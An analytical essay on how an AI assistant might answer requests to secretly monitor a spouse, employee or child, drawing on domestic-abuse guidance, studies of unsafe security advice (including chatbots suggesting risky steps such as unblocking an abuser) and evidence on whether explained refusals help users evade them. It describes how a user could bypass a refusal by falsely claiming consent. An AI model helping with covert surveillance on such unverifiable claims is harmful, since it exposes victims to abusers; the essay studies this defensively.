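For a husband who suspects an affair, the closest lawful alternative is to talk to his wife, but Reply 4 doesn't suggest it. Suggesting it is risky if either of them is violent. A husband who is afraid of his wife could provoke an attack by confronting her, and a controlling husband could interrogate her until she hands over her phone.

If the user and the person they want to monitor can both talk safely, the assistant can reduce the risk by suggesting that the user share their worries with that person. This wording lets the user talk about themselves, whereas "ask her to be honest with you" implies that she has been lying.

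### Help for someone who is afraid

A man who wants to know when his violent wife is coming home may mainly need time to get himself and the children out of the way. He can prepare for that without tracking her by making a safety plan, which sets out where he could go, whom he would call and what he would take. WomensLaw's *How can I plan for my safety* says that local domestic violence programs help people make plans that also cover their technology. WomensLaw, a legal information site run by the US National Network to End Domestic Violence (NNEDV), serves survivors of any sex despite its name. *Technology Safety Planning with Survivors*, a tip sheet from Georgia's state coalition against domestic violence (GCADV), says that advocates at the National Domestic Violence Hotline also have training on technology.

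How he contacts them matters too. NNEDV's *Securing Devices & Accounts* treats the abuser's level of access to devices and accounts as a key part of assessing risk. If his wife reads his phone, she may find the hotline's number in his call history, or his conversation with the assistant. WomensLaw's *Abuse Involving Connected Devices* advises people in this position to look up evidence and court procedures on a computer elsewhere, such as at a public library. An assistant can pass this on in one sentence without giving an abuser anything he can use against his wife.

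In some US states, a judge can order something close to what the frightened husband wanted by requiring a person who has committed domestic violence to carry a GPS device. An active device alerts the victim when the offender enters a forbidden area, while a passive one may upload the offender's movements only once a day, which is too late to warn anyone. WomensLaw cautions that even active tracking depends on working equipment and a quick police response. The order differs from secret tracking because the wife knows about it and a judge has found it justified.

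### When correct advice puts someone in danger

If someone removes spyware from their phone, the abuser may notice that the information has stopped arriving. Resetting the phone could also erase evidence of the spying. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, measured how often online sources recommend unsafe steps like these. Their study is the broadest of its type because it covers web searches and forums as well as chatbots.

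They began with 3,267 posts written between 2014 and 2024 on r/Stalking, a Reddit forum. They used a language model to turn the posts into short questions and removed 242 that seemed to come from people with abusive aims. That left 2,797 questions from victims. They searched Google for each one, which produced 27,162 usable web pages, and collected the comments Reddit users had left under the original posts. They also put 50 of the questions to GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two chatbots for survivors, HopeChat and Ruth.

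Two researchers compared the answers to those 50 questions with reference answers based on official documentation and specialist guidance. They labelled an answer damaging if any part of it could increase the danger, destroy evidence or alert the abuser, even if the rest was sound.

| Source | Answers checked | Fully supported | Damaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant web pages | 236 | 7.8% | 17.3% |
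| Relevant Reddit threads | 30 | 0% | 13.3% |
| Chatbot replies | 250 | 16.8% | 19.6% |

These figures don't show that chatbots are more dangerous than forums. The researchers left out irrelevant pages and threads but counted every chatbot reply. The forum sample was also small, since 13.3% of 30 threads is four. The two researchers agreed only moderately about the web pages before they settled their differences. The study measured the advice but didn't measure what happened to people who followed it. The study is still good evidence that ordinary security advice often omits the other person's likely reaction.

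One web page advised a victim to delete a harasser's voicemails, which could have been evidence. Other pages recommended removing spyware, deleting accounts or resetting devices without first discussing surveillance or escalation. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abusive Facebook contact to recover old messages, without considering the risk of renewed contact. The chatbots also sometimes recommended confronting the abuser without discussing how the abuser might respond.

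Tabassum and colleagues recommend offering low-risk steps first and explaining the consequences of any step that an abuser could notice or the user can't undo. For example, someone who finds a tracker in their car could photograph it in place and speak to an advocate before removing it. The order of the steps therefore matters as much as their accuracy when an assistant helps survivors secure their own phones.

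Telling a frightened person to search the web is a poor substitute for specific help, such as the name of a suitable service. For 65.5% of the questions, at least one of the pages Google returned contained a link that two or more security tools had flagged as suspicious or malicious. Official sites may have little about monitoring. Srirag, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Case Study of Australian Web Resources Against Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, used software to classify 52,605 pages from Australian government, charity and service websites. Controlling behaviours and privacy violations each appeared on fewer than 1% of the pages, and much of the material required late secondary or early university reading skills.

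### Records and evidence for court

The parent with a custody hearing wants proof of his wife's drinking. According to WomensLaw, the easiest evidence to get is what is already in his own accounts and devices. He can save messages she sent him, with the date, her number and the surrounding conversation, so a judge can see the context. He can also keep a log of what happened, when, and who else saw it.

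Even this can be dangerous if she is violent. Some apps notify the sender when someone takes a screenshot, and a shared cloud account may show her what he has saved. BCSTH, an association of women's shelters and services in British Columbia, warns in *Safely Preserving Digital Evidence of Technology Facilitated Violence* (2025) that posting the evidence online can alert an abuser and prompt them to delete or hide more of it. It suggests asking a support worker when and how to collect evidence without tipping off the abuser.

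He may be able to use a court to get messages he doesn't already have, but he can't count on it. Stephenson, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Evidence of Technology-Facilitated Abuse in Wisconsin*, interviewed 19 advocates, attorneys, police officers and others who help survivors with legal cases. The interviewees described technology companies as reluctant to release records, and survivors often needed some evidence before they could seek a subpoena, a legal order to hand over more evidence. People who applied for a restraining order, which bars an abuser from contact, had about two weeks before the hearing. One participant said that left no time to find out who had sent an anonymous email.

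Evidence doesn't guarantee success either. In one case, an abuser produced an edited version of a text conversation. The judge couldn't tell which version was real and denied the restraining order. Blocking an abuser stopped the messages that would have supported an application, but a survivor who didn't block him might have to explain why. Stephenson and colleagues studied only one state and mostly heard about partner abuse, but these difficulties back up the advice that support staff shouldn't promise a solution.

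WomensLaw's *Is electronic surveillance illegal?* explains that many US states let people record a conversation they are part of without telling the others, while some require everyone's consent. Secretly recording other people's conversations is usually illegal. Laws on opening a spouse's accounts also vary, and shared devices and marital property complicate them. An assistant that doesn't know where the user lives shouldn't tell him that a recording is lawful. It can suggest that he ask a lawyer first, since a secret recording might also count against him in a custody case.

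Co-parenting apps are a safer option for separated parents. They keep messages and the visiting schedule in one place that lawyers and courts can see, and WomensLaw notes that this record may deter an abusive parent from using the messages to harass the other. An assistant can suggest these apps even when it can't tell which parent is abusive, because both parents know about the record and it covers only what they write to each other. The record wouldn't prove that the mother drinks, though, and some parents can't afford the subscription.

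### Managers and employees

A manager who wants to read an employee's private chats often has a narrower problem, such as a suspected leak or doubts about someone's hours. UK rules require employers to start from that problem. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) tells them to define their purpose, choose the least intrusive way to achieve it and inform workers about the monitoring. Employers must also assess the impact in writing before monitoring that is likely to pose a high risk to people. In one ICO example, a few remote workers start later than their timesheets show, and the employer responds by letting senior managers view webcam images of staff. This is probably unlawful because the employer could have checked login times and asked the workers to explain any differences.

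The ICO regards consent as usually unsuitable at work, so the employee's signed consent wouldn't solve the manager's problem. The ICO does allow secret monitoring in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime or gross misconduct. Senior management must authorize the monitoring, and it should be brief and targeted. In most circumstances it should not capture messages that workers would reasonably expect to be private, such as personal emails. An assistant could give these conditions to someone writing a company policy. But if the assistant listed them to a manager who had just asked to read one woman's chats, he could simply say he suspected gross misconduct. The assistant would do better to send him to the company's legal or personnel department, where someone can check whether his suspicion has any basis.

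EU law has much the same requirements, since the UK's rules grew out of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. Member states can add stricter rules for workplaces. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, ruled on a similar case in 2017. A Romanian company had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on an account he had opened for work. The court found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because Romanian judges had not established whether the company had warned him in advance.

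New York State's law is narrower. Private employers that monitor email, phone calls or internet use must tell new employees in writing, get them to acknowledge the notice and display it where staff can see it. They don't have to show that the monitoring is proportionate. Managers in New York and London could therefore get different answers about what is legal, but an assistant can tell both that it won't help them read someone's chats in secret, and offer to help draft a notice to staff or a question for the legal department.

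### Parents and teenagers

Parents can lawfully do some kinds of monitoring that spouses can't. For example, WomensLaw lists a parent tracking a minor child's whereabouts as a lawful use of GPS. An assistant can therefore help a parent set up controls on a child's phone, but it should help them do so openly and in a way that suits the child's age. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child advised in 2021 that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and take account of children's growing capacity to decide for themselves. Under the UK ICO's code for online services used by children, a service should show the child an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring them.

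A parent might approve a young child's contacts and apps. With a sixteen-year-old, a parent might agree on location sharing for late nights out and on when the parent will look. Neither requires reading private messages. If a parent is worried that a daughter's boyfriend is controlling her, secretly reading her phone would repeat what he may be doing. eSafety instead recommends talking about boundaries and consent, avoiding blame and ultimatums, and offering support even if she isn't ready to leave him.

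A tracker on a child can also track an adult. One participant in the study by Stephenson and colleagues described a case in which a parent's tracker turned up in the other parent's car. The first parent was going to say it had fallen out of the child's backpack. An assistant that helps a separated parent track a child should therefore suggest telling the other parent or, if the parents disagree, asking the family court. A parent who objects may be more interested in monitoring the other household than the child.

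### Reply 4 in the hands of a victim and an abuser

Each suggestion in Reply 4 should help a husband whose wife beats him without giving a controlling husband more power over his wife.

| Suggestion | If she is violent | If he is controlling |
|---|---|---|
| Share locations openly | Shows her where to find him, even at a lawyer's office | Gives him a tracker that she can't safely refuse |
| Keep a dated record | Supports his account, but she may find it | Lets him note her movements, though only those he witnesses |
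| Save the messages she has sent | Preserves evidence he already has | Lets him pick out her angriest replies, but gives him no new access |
| Contact a domestic abuse service | Gets him an advocate and a safety plan | Takes up the service's time, and he may pose as a victim |
| Ask a family lawyer | Tells him what a court can order | Helps him fight her in court, where she can answer |

An assistant should not suggest location sharing in its first reply to a man who asks to track his wife without her knowing. Location sharing works for couples who trust each other, and he has given no sign that he and his wife do. The assistant can explain it to people who ask how to share their locations with each other.

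The other suggestions are safer because they give him no new access to her phone or movements. The service and the lawyer have the further advantage that they can ask questions and learn more than an assistant can from one message. A court also hears from the wife, although the Wisconsin cases show that judges can get it wrong. A revised version could add the missing warning about the record and say whom the domestic abuse service is for:

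> "I won't help you see her messages or location in secret, because she would have no say in it. If you are afraid of her, a domestic abuse service for victims can help you plan for your safety and decide whether it is safe to keep a record. It is safer to contact them from a phone or computer she can't get into. If you need evidence for a custody case, you can save the messages she has sent you and ask a family lawyer what the court can obtain. If you are worried that she is seeing someone else, you could tell her, as long as you can both talk about it safely."

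This is slightly longer than the original, but it has something for the frightened husband, the parent and the jealous husband. The last sentence is the weakest part because it relies on the husband to judge what is safe for his wife as well as for himself. A controlling man may sincerely believe that she has nothing to fear from him.

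## Whether explaining a refusal teaches people to get round it

A controlling husband can search any refusal for clues about what to write next. Even the revised Reply 4 shows him that the assistant objects to secrecy and cares whether his wife has a say. This is one argument for leaving reasons out, as Anthropic allows Claude to do. But some explanations would help him much more than others.

### Values, categories and conditions

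A refusal can reveal the value at stake ("she would have no say"), the category of help the assistant declines ("secret tracking"), or the condition under which it would help ("I can only help if she has agreed"). Reply 4 reveals a value and a category, while Reply 3 reveals that condition.

Reply 3 coaches the husband by showing him that his wife's agreement alone would reverse the refusal. He can then simply say that she agreed, whether or not she did. If he lies and the assistant believes him, it helps him spy on her. If it still refuses, Reply 3 was misleading, and a husband whose wife really had agreed would have good reason to feel cheated.

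His sentence is an unverifiable claim, a statement about the user's role, motive or permission that the assistant cannot check. Stating a condition is dangerous when the user can claim to meet it, the assistant can't check the claim, and the claim changes what the assistant will do. Without any one of these, most of the danger goes. "Each of you has to turn on sharing from your own phone" is also a condition, but his wife has to meet it herself. (It is not a perfect safeguard, since he may know her passcode.)

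Knowing the value behind the refusal is less useful to him for getting round it, because the assistant can believe him when he says his wife has a say and still offer only help that she would know about.

He learns from the category that secrecy was the problem, so he may leave that out of his next request. This gains him little, for the same reason. But a very detailed category can give away too much. If a refusal listed every forbidden feature of a spying app, he could ask about any feature missing from the list.

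An assistant can therefore safely explain the values and categories behind a refusal only if rewording the request to sound innocent doesn't get the user the covert methods. OpenAI accepts in its 2025 Model Spec that wording will sometimes make a difference. The assistant should refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting, but it may tell a shop owner which methods to look out for, even though a thief could use the answer. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" and treats any abuse as misuse by the person. The compromise is reasonable for shoplifting, since a list of common methods adds little to what thieves know. It would be much worse for a wife whose husband needs only the name of an app to monitor her secretly.

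### Why the assistant shouldn't ask about intent

Under the 2025 Spec, an assistant should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. It therefore should not try to tell the jealous husband from the frightened one by asking why he wants to know. The Spec's example is a question about the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should do the calculation, which is ordinary geometry, without asking whether the user means to build the bomb. It should decline if the user has already volunteered that he wants to buy enough explosives to fill it.

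In the part of the Spec on political persuasion, OpenAI gives a reason that also fits this rule. In its example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the assistant to change his mind about a candidate. The assistant may give him general arguments but should not tailor them to him, because otherwise "anyone can circumvent the policy by pretending" to be the person they want to manipulate. OpenAI says this only about persuasion, but the same reasoning applies to a husband who could pretend to have his wife's permission to monitor her.

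The Spec is stricter about restricted content, which includes sensitive personal data. It allows no "good cause" exception, even for research that seems legitimate, so nobody gains anything by inventing a good cause.

Questions are still acceptable when the answer affects only which alternative the assistant suggests. In one of the Spec's examples, a user asks for a mayor's personal phone number. The assistant declines and invites the user to explain why they want to call, so that it can suggest an official channel, but it won't give out the personal number whatever the user says. An assistant could similarly refuse the husband's request, give him the alternatives in Reply 4, and then ask whether he is worried about his safety, a custody case or something else.

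### People with a genuine claim

The obvious objection is that some people do have the authority they claim. A woman may be the legal guardian of a father with dementia who has twice got lost on the way home. A private investigator may have a licence and a lawful assignment. Neither can prove it in a chat, and if the assistant ignores every such claim because some people lie, it will deny help to people who are telling the truth.

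An assistant can reduce this problem by telling everyone about lawful routes, without requiring a claim first. It can say that a court can decide what a guardian may do, that a care service can advise on someone who wanders, and that a company's legal department can authorize an investigation. Unlike an assistant, these bodies can examine documents. The assistant could also help the daughter choose a tracker that her father wears openly and his carers know about. It could give anyone the same help, because a visible device is of little use for spying.

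The investigator loses less, since a professional should not need a chatbot to explain investigative methods. The assistant can still help organize documents or draft questions for a lawyer.

This doesn't fully answer the objection. Courts are slow, lawyers are expensive, and if the father is missing now, his daughter needs to call the police first. Some guardians will get less help than they are entitled to. But a guardian who is refused a secret method can usually use an open one, whereas a wife whose husband falsely claims to be her guardian may lose her privacy without ever finding out.

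### Whether users reword their requests

No known experiment has varied the reason for refusing a monitoring request and counted how many users came back with a new claim. The evidence about what people do after a refusal is only indirect.

*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) found that when ChatGPT stated a limitation, some undergraduates rewrote the request and others ended the conversation. One student asked it to answer a job interview question, then tried again after it replied that an AI has no personal qualifications. When ChatGPT couldn't see the images of two colouring-book pages, another student replied with a one-word insult and left. Within a few encounters, students knew when to expect such a refusal and roughly how ChatGPT would word it.

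These refusals were about what ChatGPT could do, so the students had no rule to evade. The finding still suggests that people learn the pattern of an assistant's refusals from experience, even if nobody explains it. It also shows that rewording is often innocent. A survivor whose first question sounded like a monitoring request has every right to ask it more clearly.

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that when a chatbot refused in the same words turn after turn, users escalated or stopped interacting. It recommends following a refusal with something that keeps the conversation going, such as acknowledging the user's point of view. If a husband keeps asking, the assistant could respond to whatever he has added, such as a mention of the children, while still withholding the monitoring method.

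Nahar and colleagues' experiment measured people's satisfaction over a fixed series of answers, not whether they tried again after a refusal. It found that people with a strong need for definite answers were more negative about systems that refused. A jealous husband who can't bear not knowing may be like them, and he might be more persistent than most people, but the experiment didn't test persistence.

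A direct test would be to randomly give people who ask for secret monitoring either Reply 3 or Reply 4, then count how many in each group go on to say that the other person has agreed. Since their first message said that the person must not know, a later claim of consent would be hard to explain innocently.

### Explained removals on Reddit

Much more evidence comes from Reddit, a website made up of discussion forums. Volunteer moderators and automated tools remove posts that break a forum's rules, sometimes with an explanation. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, analysed 32 million posts and found that offering an explanation reduced the odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots.

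Newer studies mostly found the same. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a study by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu of about 10,000 users and more than 99,000 posts in 40 subreddits. After a removal, users broke the rules less often and their posts earned more upvotes. Both effects were stronger when users had received a reason or guideline. Onlookers may learn less from explanations. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) found that people who had commented in a thread where a moderator explained a removal later posted more than similar users, but their posts were not significantly better.

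These results are weaker evidence against the fear that explanations teach evasion than they seem, because researchers usually measure improvement by counting later removals, and a user who has learned to hide violations also has fewer posts removed. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Who, Why, and How* that it is unclear whether people who carry on posting after an explanation have accepted the rule or found a way round it. Their measure can't settle the question because it counts anyone who keeps posting without unusually many removals as compliant.

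Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million moderation messages sent to 9.3 million users between 2021 and 2025, and found that how users behaved after a message depended on the offence as well as the wording. Longer messages were associated with more resistance, meaning a high rate of further removals. This association was nearly five times as strong for harmful or illegal content as for account problems, such as an account being too new. When the problem was formatting, which users can easily correct, messages that reasoned step by step were associated with less resistance. For harmful content, few features of the wording were associated with better behaviour, and the researchers concluded that moderators can stop such users from posting but can't easily change their behaviour through wording.

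The study weakly supports keeping the reason to one sentence, since a request to spy on a wife is closer to harmful content than to a formatting mistake. The support is weak because the study was observational and moderators may write their longest messages to the worst offenders. Most users also had no further removals, whatever the message said.

The best evidence on evasion comes from a randomized experiment in *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested a feature that shows people the relevant rule while they are writing and can block a post until it complies. They randomly gave it to about half of 97,616 users in 33 subreddits and tracked each user for 28 days.

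| Posts | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 85,421 | 80,593 |
| Submitted | 53,500 | 46,522 |
| Not removed | 23,268 | 24,527 |

People who saw the rules submitted fewer posts, but more of their posts stayed up. Removals by Reddit's automatic filter fell by 34.9%. Removals by human moderators didn't change significantly overall, but among users who submitted at least one post, they were 17.7% higher with the feature.

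Horta Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that some people gave up when they saw that the forum didn't allow their post, while others changed it just enough to get past the filter, leaving a human to catch it. The 17.7% figure is less reliable than the others because the feature affected who submitted a post, so the groups it compares were no longer random. Still, it is the clearest sign in this research that the same explanation can make some people comply and help others get round the rules.

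Most of these rules are also much easier to enforce than a rule about consent. In r/AskReddit, for example, every title must end with a question mark, and anyone can see whether it does. A moderator can safely state that condition because a user can satisfy it only by doing what the forum wants. One participant in *Transparency in moderation really matters*, an online discussion of the 2019 study, recommended giving people reasons they could use to fix a removed post. That is good advice for a forum but would be bad advice for refusing a monitoring request, because the user can meet the stated condition by changing his story.

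A private chat also has no moderator to catch what the filter missed. On Reddit, the post itself is the violation, and other people can report it. If a husband lies to an assistant, the harm happens later on his wife's phone, where the assistant and other people may never see it. Reddit users may also obey a rule because they want to remain welcome in a forum, and a husband doesn't have that reason to obey a chatbot.

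### The ban on advertising spyware

Google's experience with spyware advertising is closer in subject, because the disputed claim was about who would be watched. Google's *Update to Enabling Dishonest Behavior policy (August 2020)* (2020) banned advertisements for products marketed "with the express purpose of tracking or monitoring another person" without authorization. The ban took effect on 11 August 2020 and specifically covered spyware for monitoring a partner's texts, calls or browsing. It exempted private investigation services and products that let parents monitor their underage children.

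The exception for parents covers many apps that people can also use to spy on adults. Before the ban began, security experts told CyberScoop that many spying apps already described themselves as tools for parents (*Google bans stalkerware marketing in ad policy adjustment, but leaves big loophole*). Kristin Del Rosso of the security company Lookout said such an app was "not fundamentally different from other surveillanceware" apart from its marketing and packaging.

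TechCrunch found seven companies known for such software still advertising in Google's search results after the deadline, according to Slashdot's *'Stalkerware' Phone Spying Apps Have Escaped Google's Ad Ban*. Google removed one company's advertisements and said that enforcement is not always immediate. Google also said that the exceptions might allow some vendors to advertise within the rules, according to TechRadar's *Ads for spying apps are evading Google filters*.

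Nearly two years later, the security company Certo Software found that searches about tracking a wife or girlfriend commonly returned ads for spying services. MIT Technology Review confirmed the finding in an article that Malwarebytes reproduced as *Google is failing to enforce its own ban on ads for stalkerware* (2022). XDA Developers' *Google has failed to execute its ban on stalkerware ads* adds that some of the advertisers addressed parents on their websites while paying to appear in searches about spying on partners. Google again said it was removing ads that broke its policy.

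Many vendors used the parental label before Google's ban, so the exception mainly made an existing label more valuable rather than teaching them what to call their products. Some of the advertisements found in 2022 openly promised to help people spy on their partners, which none of the exceptions allowed. Poor enforcement explains those advertisements better than vendors learning from the exception does. Still, the case shows that a label is very easy to adopt, and that a company can use it on its website while selling to the people the policy was meant to stop.

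The vendors are businesses with a financial reason to study the policy, whereas a husband in a private chat may ask once and give up. But Google had more information to check them with than an assistant has. It could compare a company's website with the searches the company paid to appear in, and it could return to the same advertiser later. An assistant can notice that a husband who now says his wife has agreed wrote "without her knowing" two messages earlier, but it may not see that message if he starts a new conversation.

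Google published its rule but declined to tell CyberScoop how it enforced it, because it feared that bad actors would use the details. Similarly, an assistant can say that it won't help with secret monitoring and leave out the words or details that prompted the refusal.

Del Rosso also proposed a test that doesn't depend on the label. She said that tracking software should be clearly identifiable and that the phone's user should be able to tell when it is running. An assistant could apply this test to anyone who asks about monitoring a child's phone. A father would still get help supervising his son, but a husband who invented a son in order to monitor his wife would get instructions only for software that she could see on her phone.
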